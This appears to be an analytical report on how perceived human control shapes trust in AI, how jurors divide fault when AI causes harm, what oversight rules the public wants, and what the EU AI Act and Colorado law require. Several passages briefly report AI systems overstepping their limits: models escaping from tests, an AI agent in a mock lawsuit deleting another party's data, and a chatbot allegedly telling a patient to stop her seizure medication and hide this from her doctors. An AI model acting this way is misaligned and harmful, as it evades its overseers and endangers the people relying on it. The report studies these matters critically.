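*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) uses a common definition of trust in a system, the belief that it will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. People can believe the same of a person or a company, but for different reasons. If a hospital tells patients that a nurse confirms every ranking its triage tool makes, one patient may trust the hospital more because it seems careful, and trust the tool less because it apparently needs checking. Another may think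 the hospital has complete control over the tool and still distrust it because she suspects the hospital bought the tool to save money.

Who has control also matters. Most of the relevant experiments are about participants' own control, but the hospital's patients have to rely on the nurse's.

### Forecasts that people can adjust

Many people avoid algorithms that predict better than they do, especially after seeing the algorithms make a mistake. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a 2020 review by Burton and others identified a lack of perceived control as one of the five main causes of this aversion.

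*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to rely on an algorithm when they had some control over its predictions. Participants were paid to predict the percentile ranks of real high school students on a maths test. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, while others could adjust them a little. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on hourly bicycle rentals, with a model that was off by about 80 bikes.

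| What people predicted | Permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores (laboratory) | None | 32% |
| Test scores (laboratory) | Up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Test scores (online) | None | 47% |
| Test scores (online) | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Test scores (online) | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Test scores (online) | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Bicycle rentals (online) | None | 51% |
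| Bicycle rentals (online) | Up to 50 bikes | 74% |

How much participants could adjust the predictions hardly mattered. A change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so participants seem to have wanted some control even if it had little effect.

But people can choose a model without trusting it. In the two experiments on test scores, Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences in confidence between people who could adjust the model and people who couldn't. Participants may have seen the adjustment as protection against a model they still doubted.

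A third experiment, with 818 people, also suggests that control builds trust. Participants first made ten predictions using a method the researchers assigned. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and later had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. When everyone then chose a method for ten more predictions, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model used it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. But the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no predictions of their own, so they had less chance to learn how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

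The preference also applies to predictions made by humans. In another of their experiments, letting people make small adjustments raised the share who relied on an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who relied on another person's predictions from 21% to 41%.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how the bicycle model worked. The charts made little difference to whether participants chose the model (64% against 60%, not significant), so control seems to matter more than explanation, at least for a simple task. Participants who could change the model's predictions as much as they liked were off by 100 bikes on average. This was worse than the model would have done alone, but better than participants who could only use the model unchanged or not use it, who were off by 128 because many chose not to use it. Control helped mainly by making people more willing to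 use the model.

Neither team used a language model, and the result may not carry over to one. A forecast is a single number that someone can adjust by a fixed amount, but chatbot users can already rewrite any answer or ask for another, and they may take that control for granted.

### Satisfied chatbot users

The closest evidence on language models comes from Pyae's survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. On five-point scales, their satisfaction averaged 4.22, their perceived control 3.33 and their trust in the chatbot's answers 3.20. Pyae concludes that a useful chatbot doesn't necessarily make its users feel in charge. That is reasonable, but the gap between satisfaction and trust was even larger than the gap between satisfaction and control, so people may find it easier to say that a chatbot helped them than to agree with a general statement about trust or control.

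Pyae doesn't report the correlation between trust and perceived control. But trust and people's habits of checking and correcting the chatbot together explained only 14% of the variation in perceived control, so the correlation can't have been stronger than about 0.37 and may have been much weaker.

Trusting the chatbot didn't seem to make people less careful. Two thirds said they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and the correlation between trust and checking was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). People who were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong trusted it slightly more, with a correlation of 0.22, but this link was not significant when Pyae compared ranks instead of scores. Even if the link is real, it could mean either that correcting a chatbot builds trust or that people correct only a chatbot they already trust.

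Pyae recruited the participants from online communities interested in technology. Most were young, and 70% were students. The survey measured trust and control with one question each. It is a useful first look at whether control and trust are correlated, but it can't show that either causes the other.

### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested settings that supposedly let people adjust a social media feed. Some settings worked and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes what appears to be the same research as showing that sham controls also increase trust, but the summary by Vaccaro et al. mentions only satisfaction.

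When the feed didn't match their expectations, users often took responsibility, even if the settings worked at random. This suggests that a sham control could protect a system's reputation, because people who think they chose the wrong setting have less reason to distrust the software. Elish's crumple zone is similar, except that here the users blame themselves.

The effect may be weaker outside an experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues also studied how people controlled their real feeds and found that using the existing settings had little impact on satisfaction. Users often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly to what they wanted to see.

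Working controls don't guarantee full trust either. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), participants compared the recommender systems they already used with a prototype designed to be more transparent and easier to control. Their average rating for control rose from 2.77 with their existing systems to 4.51 with the prototype. They also trusted the prototype more, but hesitated to trust it completely. The prototype changed both transparency and control, so it is unclear which of them improved trust.

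### Watching someone else supervise

Liu and Li studied control held by someone other than the participant in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*. Their 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, each read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the low-involvement version, an AI system only searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation. In the moderate version, the AI made the recommendation, but the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation. In the high version, the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors.

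| Average rating (1 to 7) | Low AI involvement | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |
| Trust in the AI | 3.15 | 3.52 | 3.73 |

The descriptions may have produced much of the apparent link in these figures between less human control and greater trust in an AI. Participants rated whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI's work just after reading stories that gave them the answer. Someone who gave the reviewer a low rating may only have been remembering the text. Liu and Li make this point and warn against treating control as the cause of the other ratings.

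The stories varied the AI's job as well as the reviewer's powers. An AI that analyses a legal case sounds more capable than one that finds documents, which could raise trust regardless of what the reviewer can do.

The individual ratings support this explanation. Across all 300 participants, those who thought the reviewer had more control trusted the AI slightly less, with a correlation of −0.16. But the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.04 among participants who read the same story. Given the same facts, people who thought the reviewer had more control trusted the AI about as much as everyone else, so the apparent link between control and trust comes almost entirely from differences between the stories.

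The change in trust was also small. The choice of story explained about half of the variation in perceived control but only 7% of the variation in trust. Trust stayed below the middle of the scale in every version, and the increase from moderate to high involvement was not significant.

Liu and Li didn't ask whether participants trusted the reviewer or the institution that used the AI, so their results don't show whether people lose confidence in a supervisor who merely confirms an AI's decision.

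### When a promised control fails

None of these studies tests what happens to trust when people learn that a promised human control didn't work. Liu and Li's participants knew from the start how little the reviewer did in the high-involvement version. Vaccaro's users had settings that didn't work, but those who took responsibility for the results presumably didn't know that the settings were random.

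Suppose the hospital's patients find out that the nurse who confirmed every ranking had three seconds for each. They have learned nothing new about the tool's accuracy, so they might lose more trust in the hospital, which offered the nurse as a safeguard, than in the tool. They might also lose trust in the nurse, since participants in the triage experiments held the nurse no less responsible when the tool was badly designed.

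Researchers could test this by measuring trust in the tool, the nurse and the hospital before and after people learn about the three seconds. They would also need a comparison group who are told from the start that nobody checks the rankings. If the hospital lost more trust with the hurried nurse than with no nurse, the broken promise itself would be reducing trust.

### Trust in AI companies

Two polls taken before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from tests found that most Americans already distrusted AI companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In a CNN poll from 7 to 31 May, 69% had little or no trust that the companies building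 AI tools would act in their users' best interests (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*).

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September did come afterwards. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. This is higher than the other two figures, but the questions differ too much for the figures to show a trend. Someone can worry that a company has done too little and still trust it more than its competitors.

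The same poll repeated an earlier Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society. The share who thought the effect was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March. The poll's margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance. Even if opinion did shift, the incidents were not the only news that could explain it. An Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over the danger to humanity, and AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown.

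Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%. But the survey question covers any business that uses AI, including shops and banks, and people may judge those differently from companies that build AI.

The polls also provide little evidence about whether people distrust AI companies because they think the companies lack control. CNN asked about companies' intentions towards their users, and a company can have bad intentions and complete control of its product. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that only 5% of Americans thought the organisations driving AI development represented their interests, as The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports. In the same poll, 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. People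 who doubt a company's motives may not be reassured to hear that it has firm control of its models.

Distrust is also less common in many other countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that net trust in seven of the ten leading AI brands had fallen in the United States over the past year, while trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen in nearly every market it tracked.

Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI has changed along party lines. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Guskin and Schreier point out that a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one in the meantime. If that explains the shift, people's trust in a government to regulate AI depends partly on who leads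 it, regardless of how much control it actually has over AI.

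## What happens when ordinary people decide fault in court?

Jurors in an American civil case can assign fault only to people and organisations, even if they blame a machine. An AI system is not a legal person, so it doesn't appear on the verdict form. Trellis' *Special Verdict Form*, for example, concerns the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla crashed in California in 2018. It would have had jurors divide 100% of the fault among the state transport department, Tesla and others.

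Real verdicts don't show how much the jurors blamed the machine, or whose percentage of fault grew because the jurors couldn't assign any to it. Nguyen and colleagues designed their mock-juror experiment to find out.

### Four lawsuits in three rounds

The 199 participants were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. They first had to learn a simplified legal test. Under this test, an action counts as fault if a careful person would not have acted that way, the harm would probably not have happened without the action, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. For example, a surgeon's decision to operate with unwashed hands meets all three conditions if the patient dies of an infection as a result.

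Each participant then judged two of four invented lawsuits, which produced 398 records. In each lawsuit, the victim had lost $100,000 and sued both the AI system's user and its deployer, the company that had developed it and put it into service:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan made fake recordings of an influencer begging for rescue, using one AI system and several ordinary programs, and shared them online. A scammer played one of them to her husband, who paid without calling her. Nobody could tell whether the AI system had made that recording.
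- **Weight-loss plan:** A man gave his friend an AI system's diet plan and added his own advice to fast once a week. The friend ignored the plan's warning about kidney conditions, fasted, and damaged his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The company trained the system on the file, other users extracted long passages, and the author lost his book deal.
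- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted data belonging to a shop on the same server. The shop's owner managed the server and had made no backups.

In the first round, participants divided the fault among a list of parties that included the AI system. They did this again in the second round with the AI system removed from the list. Before the third round, they learned rules for converting percentages of fault into money, and an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant would owe. They could see their earlier answers throughout.

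In the first round, 36% of participants assigned the AI system some fault in at least one lawsuit, though only a quarter of all records assigned it any. It received some fault in 40% of the manuscript records and 37% of the data loss records, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. The researchers had made sure that the deployer did not contribute to the harm in the kidnapping and diet stories. Participants who rated everyday AI systems as having more of a mind assigned the AI only slightly more fault (correlations of about 0.1).

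### Where the machine's share went

Three participants each began by assigning 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the system, the first participant moved its whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. The second increased everyone's share roughly in proportion, to 12% for the author, 47% for the company and 41% for the editor. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

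Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that the AI system's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. Blame clearly leaked in the third participant's answer but not in the first's, and the second's is debatable. If the company should answer for everything its system does, its share in the second participant's answer should have been 55%, so 8 points leaked. By this calculation, blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 records in which participants had blamed the AI system.

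But the second participant didn't change their mind about how the author, the company and the editor compared with one another. When one party leaves a list that has to total 100%, the other shares must grow. If we count only shifts beyond this proportional increase, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (This calculation leaves out two records that had given the AI system all the fault, because there were no other shares to increase.)

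The range is wide because the two calculations start from different views of what the company owes. American courts have precedents for both. A Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's 45%, for a total of 64%. In a California case where one party could not pay, the court increased the remaining shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Which calculation is right depends on whether an AI system is more like an employee or a defendant who cannot pay.

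The 27% is better evidence that removing the machine changed how people judged the humans. Even this figure may be too high, because some participants may have changed their answers anyway, and the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list.

### What one percentage point can cost

The effect of a leak depends partly on how the state treats a victim's own fault. Under *comparative negligence*, the court reduces the victim's compensation by her percentage of the fault. Under *contributory negligence*, which a few states such as Maryland still apply, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. If jurors shift one percentage point of fault to a blameless victim with a $100,000 loss, she loses $1,000 in compensation under the first rule and the whole $100,000 under the second.

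Many states compromise by barring recovery once a victim's share of the fault reaches about half. Under a 50% bar, a victim with $100,000 in damages can recover $51,000 if they are 49% at fault, but nothing if they are 50% at fault.

Other rules apply when there is more than one defendant. Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes only their own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect everything she is owed from any defendant who is at fault, which protects her if another defendant has no money. Some states allow this only against a defendant with most of the fault.

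The manuscript case shows how much these rules matter. Suppose the author lives in a state with comparative negligence and the editor has no money, so the author can collect only from the company:

| Second-round fault (author, company, editor) | Several liability | Joint and several liability for a defendant with at least 51% | Joint and several liability for any defendant at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
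| First participant (10%, 55%, 35%) | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Second participant (12%, 47%, 41%) | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Third participant (25%, 30%, 45%) | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The author could receive anything from $30,000 to $90,000, although the three participants had agreed completely when the AI system was on the list. Under contributory negligence, none of them would award him anything.

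Even a proportional increase in fault can bar a victim's claim. Suppose jurors would assign 40% of the fault to the victim, 20% to the AI system, and the rest to the two defendants, with damages of $100,000. If the company absorbs the system's share, the victim recovers $60,000. If everyone's share grows in proportion, the victim's share rises to 50%, and in a state with a 50% bar the victim recovers nothing. So the higher estimate of leakage matters to victims even though it is weak evidence about whether jurors changed their minds. Victims with no fault are unaffected because their share stays at zero.

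### When jurors know the rules

Jurors who know about a threshold might change their findings to get the victim paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the third round by teaching two thirds of participants a rule with a threshold and the rest only rules without one. Participants who learned about a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 records (3.9%), and nine of these changes helped the victim. The other participants crossed it in 3 of 131 records (2.3%).

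None of the four threshold rules had a significant effect by itself. Taken together, they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Many of the 258 records were never close to a threshold, so these figures slightly understate how often participants crossed one when it mattered most. In 137 records, the second-round answer was near the threshold and on the side that hurt the victim, and participants crossed it in 8 of these (about 6%). Only 14 of the 137 concerned contributory negligence, too few to show whether jurors would resist the harshest rule.

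Some of the changes look deliberate. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, a detail that wasn't in the story. Participants who explained why they moved fault across the rule's threshold didn't acknowledge the rule or its effect on the victim's compensation, though one wrote that the company should be "fined at a higher rate".

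Real juries may adjust their findings more often to suit the outcome they want. Jurors discuss a case together and may guess that a company can pay and a restaurant owner can't, whereas these participants worked alone and the stories didn't mention what anyone could afford. The researchers cite a study of actual verdicts by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so would deny the victim any compensation. Other differences between the states could explain this result.

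### A rule for generative AI

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be divided between them. In the manuscript case, the author would then collect $75,000 instead of $30,000 under the third participant's findings. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for hazardous substances.

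The proposal would help victims when the careless user has no money, which is a real problem whether or not jurors blame the machine. It does less to fix leakage itself. Under the third participant's findings, the author still loses $25,000 because of his own fault, and $15,000 of that loss was added only after the AI system was removed from the list. The researchers acknowledge that their rule doesn't help when blame leaks only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 records by the broader calculation.

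They also argue that jurors are unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just to get the victim paid. Among participants who learned that a company with even 1% of the fault might have to pay everything, only 2 of the 58 responses that had cleared the company changed. But this support is limited, because participants in this part of the experiment read either that there was no evidence the company's product had caused the harm or that a doctor had ruled it out. Jurors would have more room to find fault in a case with disputed facts.

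A more direct remedy would be to let jurors assign a percentage of fault to the AI system and have the court add it to the company's, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee's share. This would protect victims from both kinds of leakage, but a company might have to pay for behaviour that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. The proposed rule would also be harsh, because a small company with 1% of the fault could owe almost the entire loss if the user had no money.

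### Benavides v. Tesla

A real jury had to divide fault in a similar way in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

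The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims, but the jurors could still assign him a share. They valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's family and $70 million for Angulo, as the victims' law firm Singleton Schreiber reports. Tesla's part of the compensation is therefore:

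0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million

This is several liability, under which each party owes only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victims could also have sought the other $86.4 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement.

The victims were bystanders, and nobody assigned them any fault. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, and Marquette Law School notes that a driver who sued Tesla and was found 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states.

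### Who controlled the car?

Tesla argued that McGee was in control. In a statement quoted by WYSU (2025), the company said he had been speeding and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's system. But a pretrial order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida records that both sides agreed Autopilot stays on when a driver presses the pedal by 20%. Autopilot did not shut itself off until about 1.65 seconds before the collision, when it gave a visual alert. At 62 mph the car covers about 150 feet in that time, so a driver looking for his phone had almost no chance to stop.

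McGee could have prevented the crash earlier, by watching the road. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports that the victims' lawyer conceded McGee had been negligent but argued that Tesla had allowed distracted drivers to keep using Autopilot. According to the court's order, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but gave no audible warning and did not brake.

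The lawsuit also concerned how much McGee expected Autopilot to help him. He testified that he believed it "would assist me should I have a failure", according to the blog Cases of Note (2025). The plaintiffs said that Tesla's marketing, including the name "Autopilot", had misled him. Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers to stay attentive, so the jurors had to decide whether McGee's mistaken confidence was entirely his own fault or partly Tesla's.

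The victims said three safeguards were missing, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla. These were a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that the third could make cars brake for hazards that don't exist. This reply is reasonable for the braking system but weaker for the block on unsuitable roads. Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere, according to the victims' lawyer in Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*.

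The 67% share of fault assigned to McGee and the 33% assigned to Tesla don't directly measure how much the jurors morally blamed each. The case against Tesla rested on strict liability, so the victims did not have to prove carelessness to win compensation. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Florida allows these only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jurors evidently condemned Tesla severely even though they gave it the smaller share. They could not punish McGee because he wasn't a defendant.

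We also can't tell whether some of the 67% of fault assigned to McGee was really blame for Autopilot. The jurors could not assign fault to the software, and nobody asked them to divide the fault both with and without that option.

### The appeal

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In September, the victims' side defended the verdict by arguing that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026)). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict (Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026)).

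The judges could reduce what Tesla owes without changing the division of fault. Tesla (2025) argued in an earlier motion that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation a defendant owes, which would be about $128 million here, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supports free enterprise, wants the court to remove the punitive damages entirely, partly because the jury found someone else mainly at fault.

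### Other verdicts, and cases without one

One verdict can't show what juries usually do, especially since companies settle many of the strongest claims. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in 2023, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. The Huang case settled just before trial, so no jury decided fault. Fortune (2025) notes that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement.

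No jury verdict on harm caused by a chatbot or an AI agent appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and its partner Google settled two lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts deciding whether such lawsuits can go ahead have refused to extend Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, to chatbots. Neither the settlements nor these rulings show how jurors would divide the fault.

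Many more cases are pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October. Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026).

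If a jury hears that case, it may have to decide whether Wan shared the fault for following the plan. In the second round, mock jurors gave the man who followed the weight-loss plan 64% of the fault on average, enough for him to lose all compensation in a state with a 50% bar. But he had ignored a warning to see a doctor, whereas Wan's parents say the chatbot told her to withhold information from her doctors. If they can prove this, it should count heavily in her favour.

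The 2026 verdict closest to an AI case concerns social media. In March, a California jury found Meta and Google negligent because their apps had harmed the mental health of a woman who had used them compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $6 million and made Meta responsible for 70%, as KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. Her lawyers focused on the design of the apps rather than what other users posted, and the state attorneys general are making similar claims about the design of ChatGPT. But the jurors didn't have to judge a system that composes its own advice, so their verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat one.

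## What rules does the public want, and what do laws assume about human control?

About 8 in 10 US adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Only about half thought promoting innovation was that important, so respondents did distinguish between goals.

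Wanting humans to control AI doesn't show whether people think humans control it now, or whether they trust the government to secure that control. About 4 in 10 trusted neither major party on AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

### Off switches and human decisions

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters said in June whether they agreed with three statements about control:

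| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure that it is addressed | 84% | 7% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |

Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) notes that the institute is a think tank that favours a cautious approach to deploying AI. The format probably raised these figures, because people tend to agree with statements when they see no alternative. When the same voters had to choose between two policies, a smaller but still large majority (65%) preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review.

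The off-switch statement didn't specify how the switch would work. It could cut power to a data centre, withdraw access to a model, or control the chips the model runs on. The institute notes that researchers still consider reliable shutdown an open problem, so voters may want a guarantee that nobody can yet give. A switch also gives people only formal authority unless someone knows when to use it, and Anthropic's staff did not know this during their cybersecurity tests.

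Few people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make decisions unsupervised, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and medical priority. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26% would let it do the same for parole. A law that puts a human in charge of an AI system therefore still allows AI where the largest group wants none. Disclosure has more support, with 76% saying employers should reveal when AI evaluates workers or applicants.

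Many people also want development to slow down. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. As with the off switch finding, a group that campaigns for such limits paid for the survey.

The figures from other countries are older and concern regulation in general. In a February 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG, described by Axios, 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, but confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI ranged from 45% in the United Kingdom to 86% in China.

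### Does perceived control explain this support?

No experiment seems to have tested whether people support regulation because they think humans are losing control. Such a test would change how much control people think humans have and then measure which laws they support. The experiments on manual modes, driverless cars and triage measured blame or responsibility, and the policy polls didn't vary anyone's beliefs about control. Any causal link from perceived control to policy support is therefore an inference.

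In the Rutgers survey, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Yet in 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation. People can therefore feel quite differently about AI and still want similar rules. This gives some reason to doubt a simple link between how much control people think humans have and the rules they want, although confidence in AI isn't the same as a belief that humans control it.

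It is also hard to predict the direction of any effect that beliefs about human control have on support for regulation. A voter who thinks humans firmly control AI might see no need for a new law, or she might support mandatory supervision because she expects it to work. A voter who thinks supervision won't work might prefer a ban.

Support for a rule also depends on what people think the alternative is. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about the same ban on local data centres in two questions. It found that 57% chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety and security requirements.

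Researchers could test how perceived control affects the rules people want by telling half the participants that hospital staff can correct a triage tool's mistakes, and the other half that staff can't. Participants would then choose between no new rule, mandatory supervision and a ban. A single question about whether they support "regulation" wouldn't distinguish people who want better supervisors from people who want no tool.

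### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Some lawyers have proposed making AI systems legal persons, as companies are, so that the systems could own assets and pay for the harm they cause. *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), a handbook chapter, found that this proposal may conflict with the policies laypeople prefer.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots that caused harm, but they didn't think punishment would deter the machines or satisfy the demand for justice. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets or be physically independent, and a machine without assets can't pay a fine. People can therefore blame an AI system without wanting the law to treat it as a defendant.

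This reluctance seems sensible. If a company could place its AI system in a separate legal person with little money, victims who won their lawsuits might collect almost nothing.

The chapter's other study asked how people divide legal responsibility between a machine's user and its developer. People expected both to pay damages, but expected the developer to pay more in most situations. This fits the blame experiments, in which participants usually held the companies behind a machine at least partly responsible.

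### Laws that require a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act assumes that people can control a risky system if its developer designs it properly. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, as the European Commission's *Article 14* explains. An overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system safely, according to the text on activeMind.legal. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

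Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that a July 2026 amendment relaxed the law's general rule on staff knowledge of AI but kept the competence and training requirements for oversight.

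The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. They will apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports.

Colorado instead gives people a right to have a human reconsider certain decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the recommendation of an AI system, she can ask for "meaningful human review". The law defines this more precisely than most discussions of human oversight do:

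| What the human needs | EU AI Act | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to override or stop the system | Power to approve, change or override the decision |
| Information | Ability to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Access to the system's limits, types of input and main factors; must consider primary evidence |
| Skill | Competence and training | Training in conducting the review |
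| Independence | Awareness of automation bias | Must not default to the system's output |
| Time | Not mentioned, though "support" could include it | Not mentioned in the definition |

Neither law explicitly mentions time, although a lack of time can make every other item useless. The nurse with three seconds per patient could be well trained, understand automation bias and have full authority to override the tool, but still have too little time to judge whether to override it.

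Colorado's right to review has large exceptions. The bank has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules the state adopted on 19 November, a company that refuses a review on this ground must give specific evidence for its decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law also exempts most healthcare organisations from these duties, except in employment decisions. A Colorado hospital would generally have to tell patients only that it uses advanced technologies, and would not have to offer a human review of their triage ranking.

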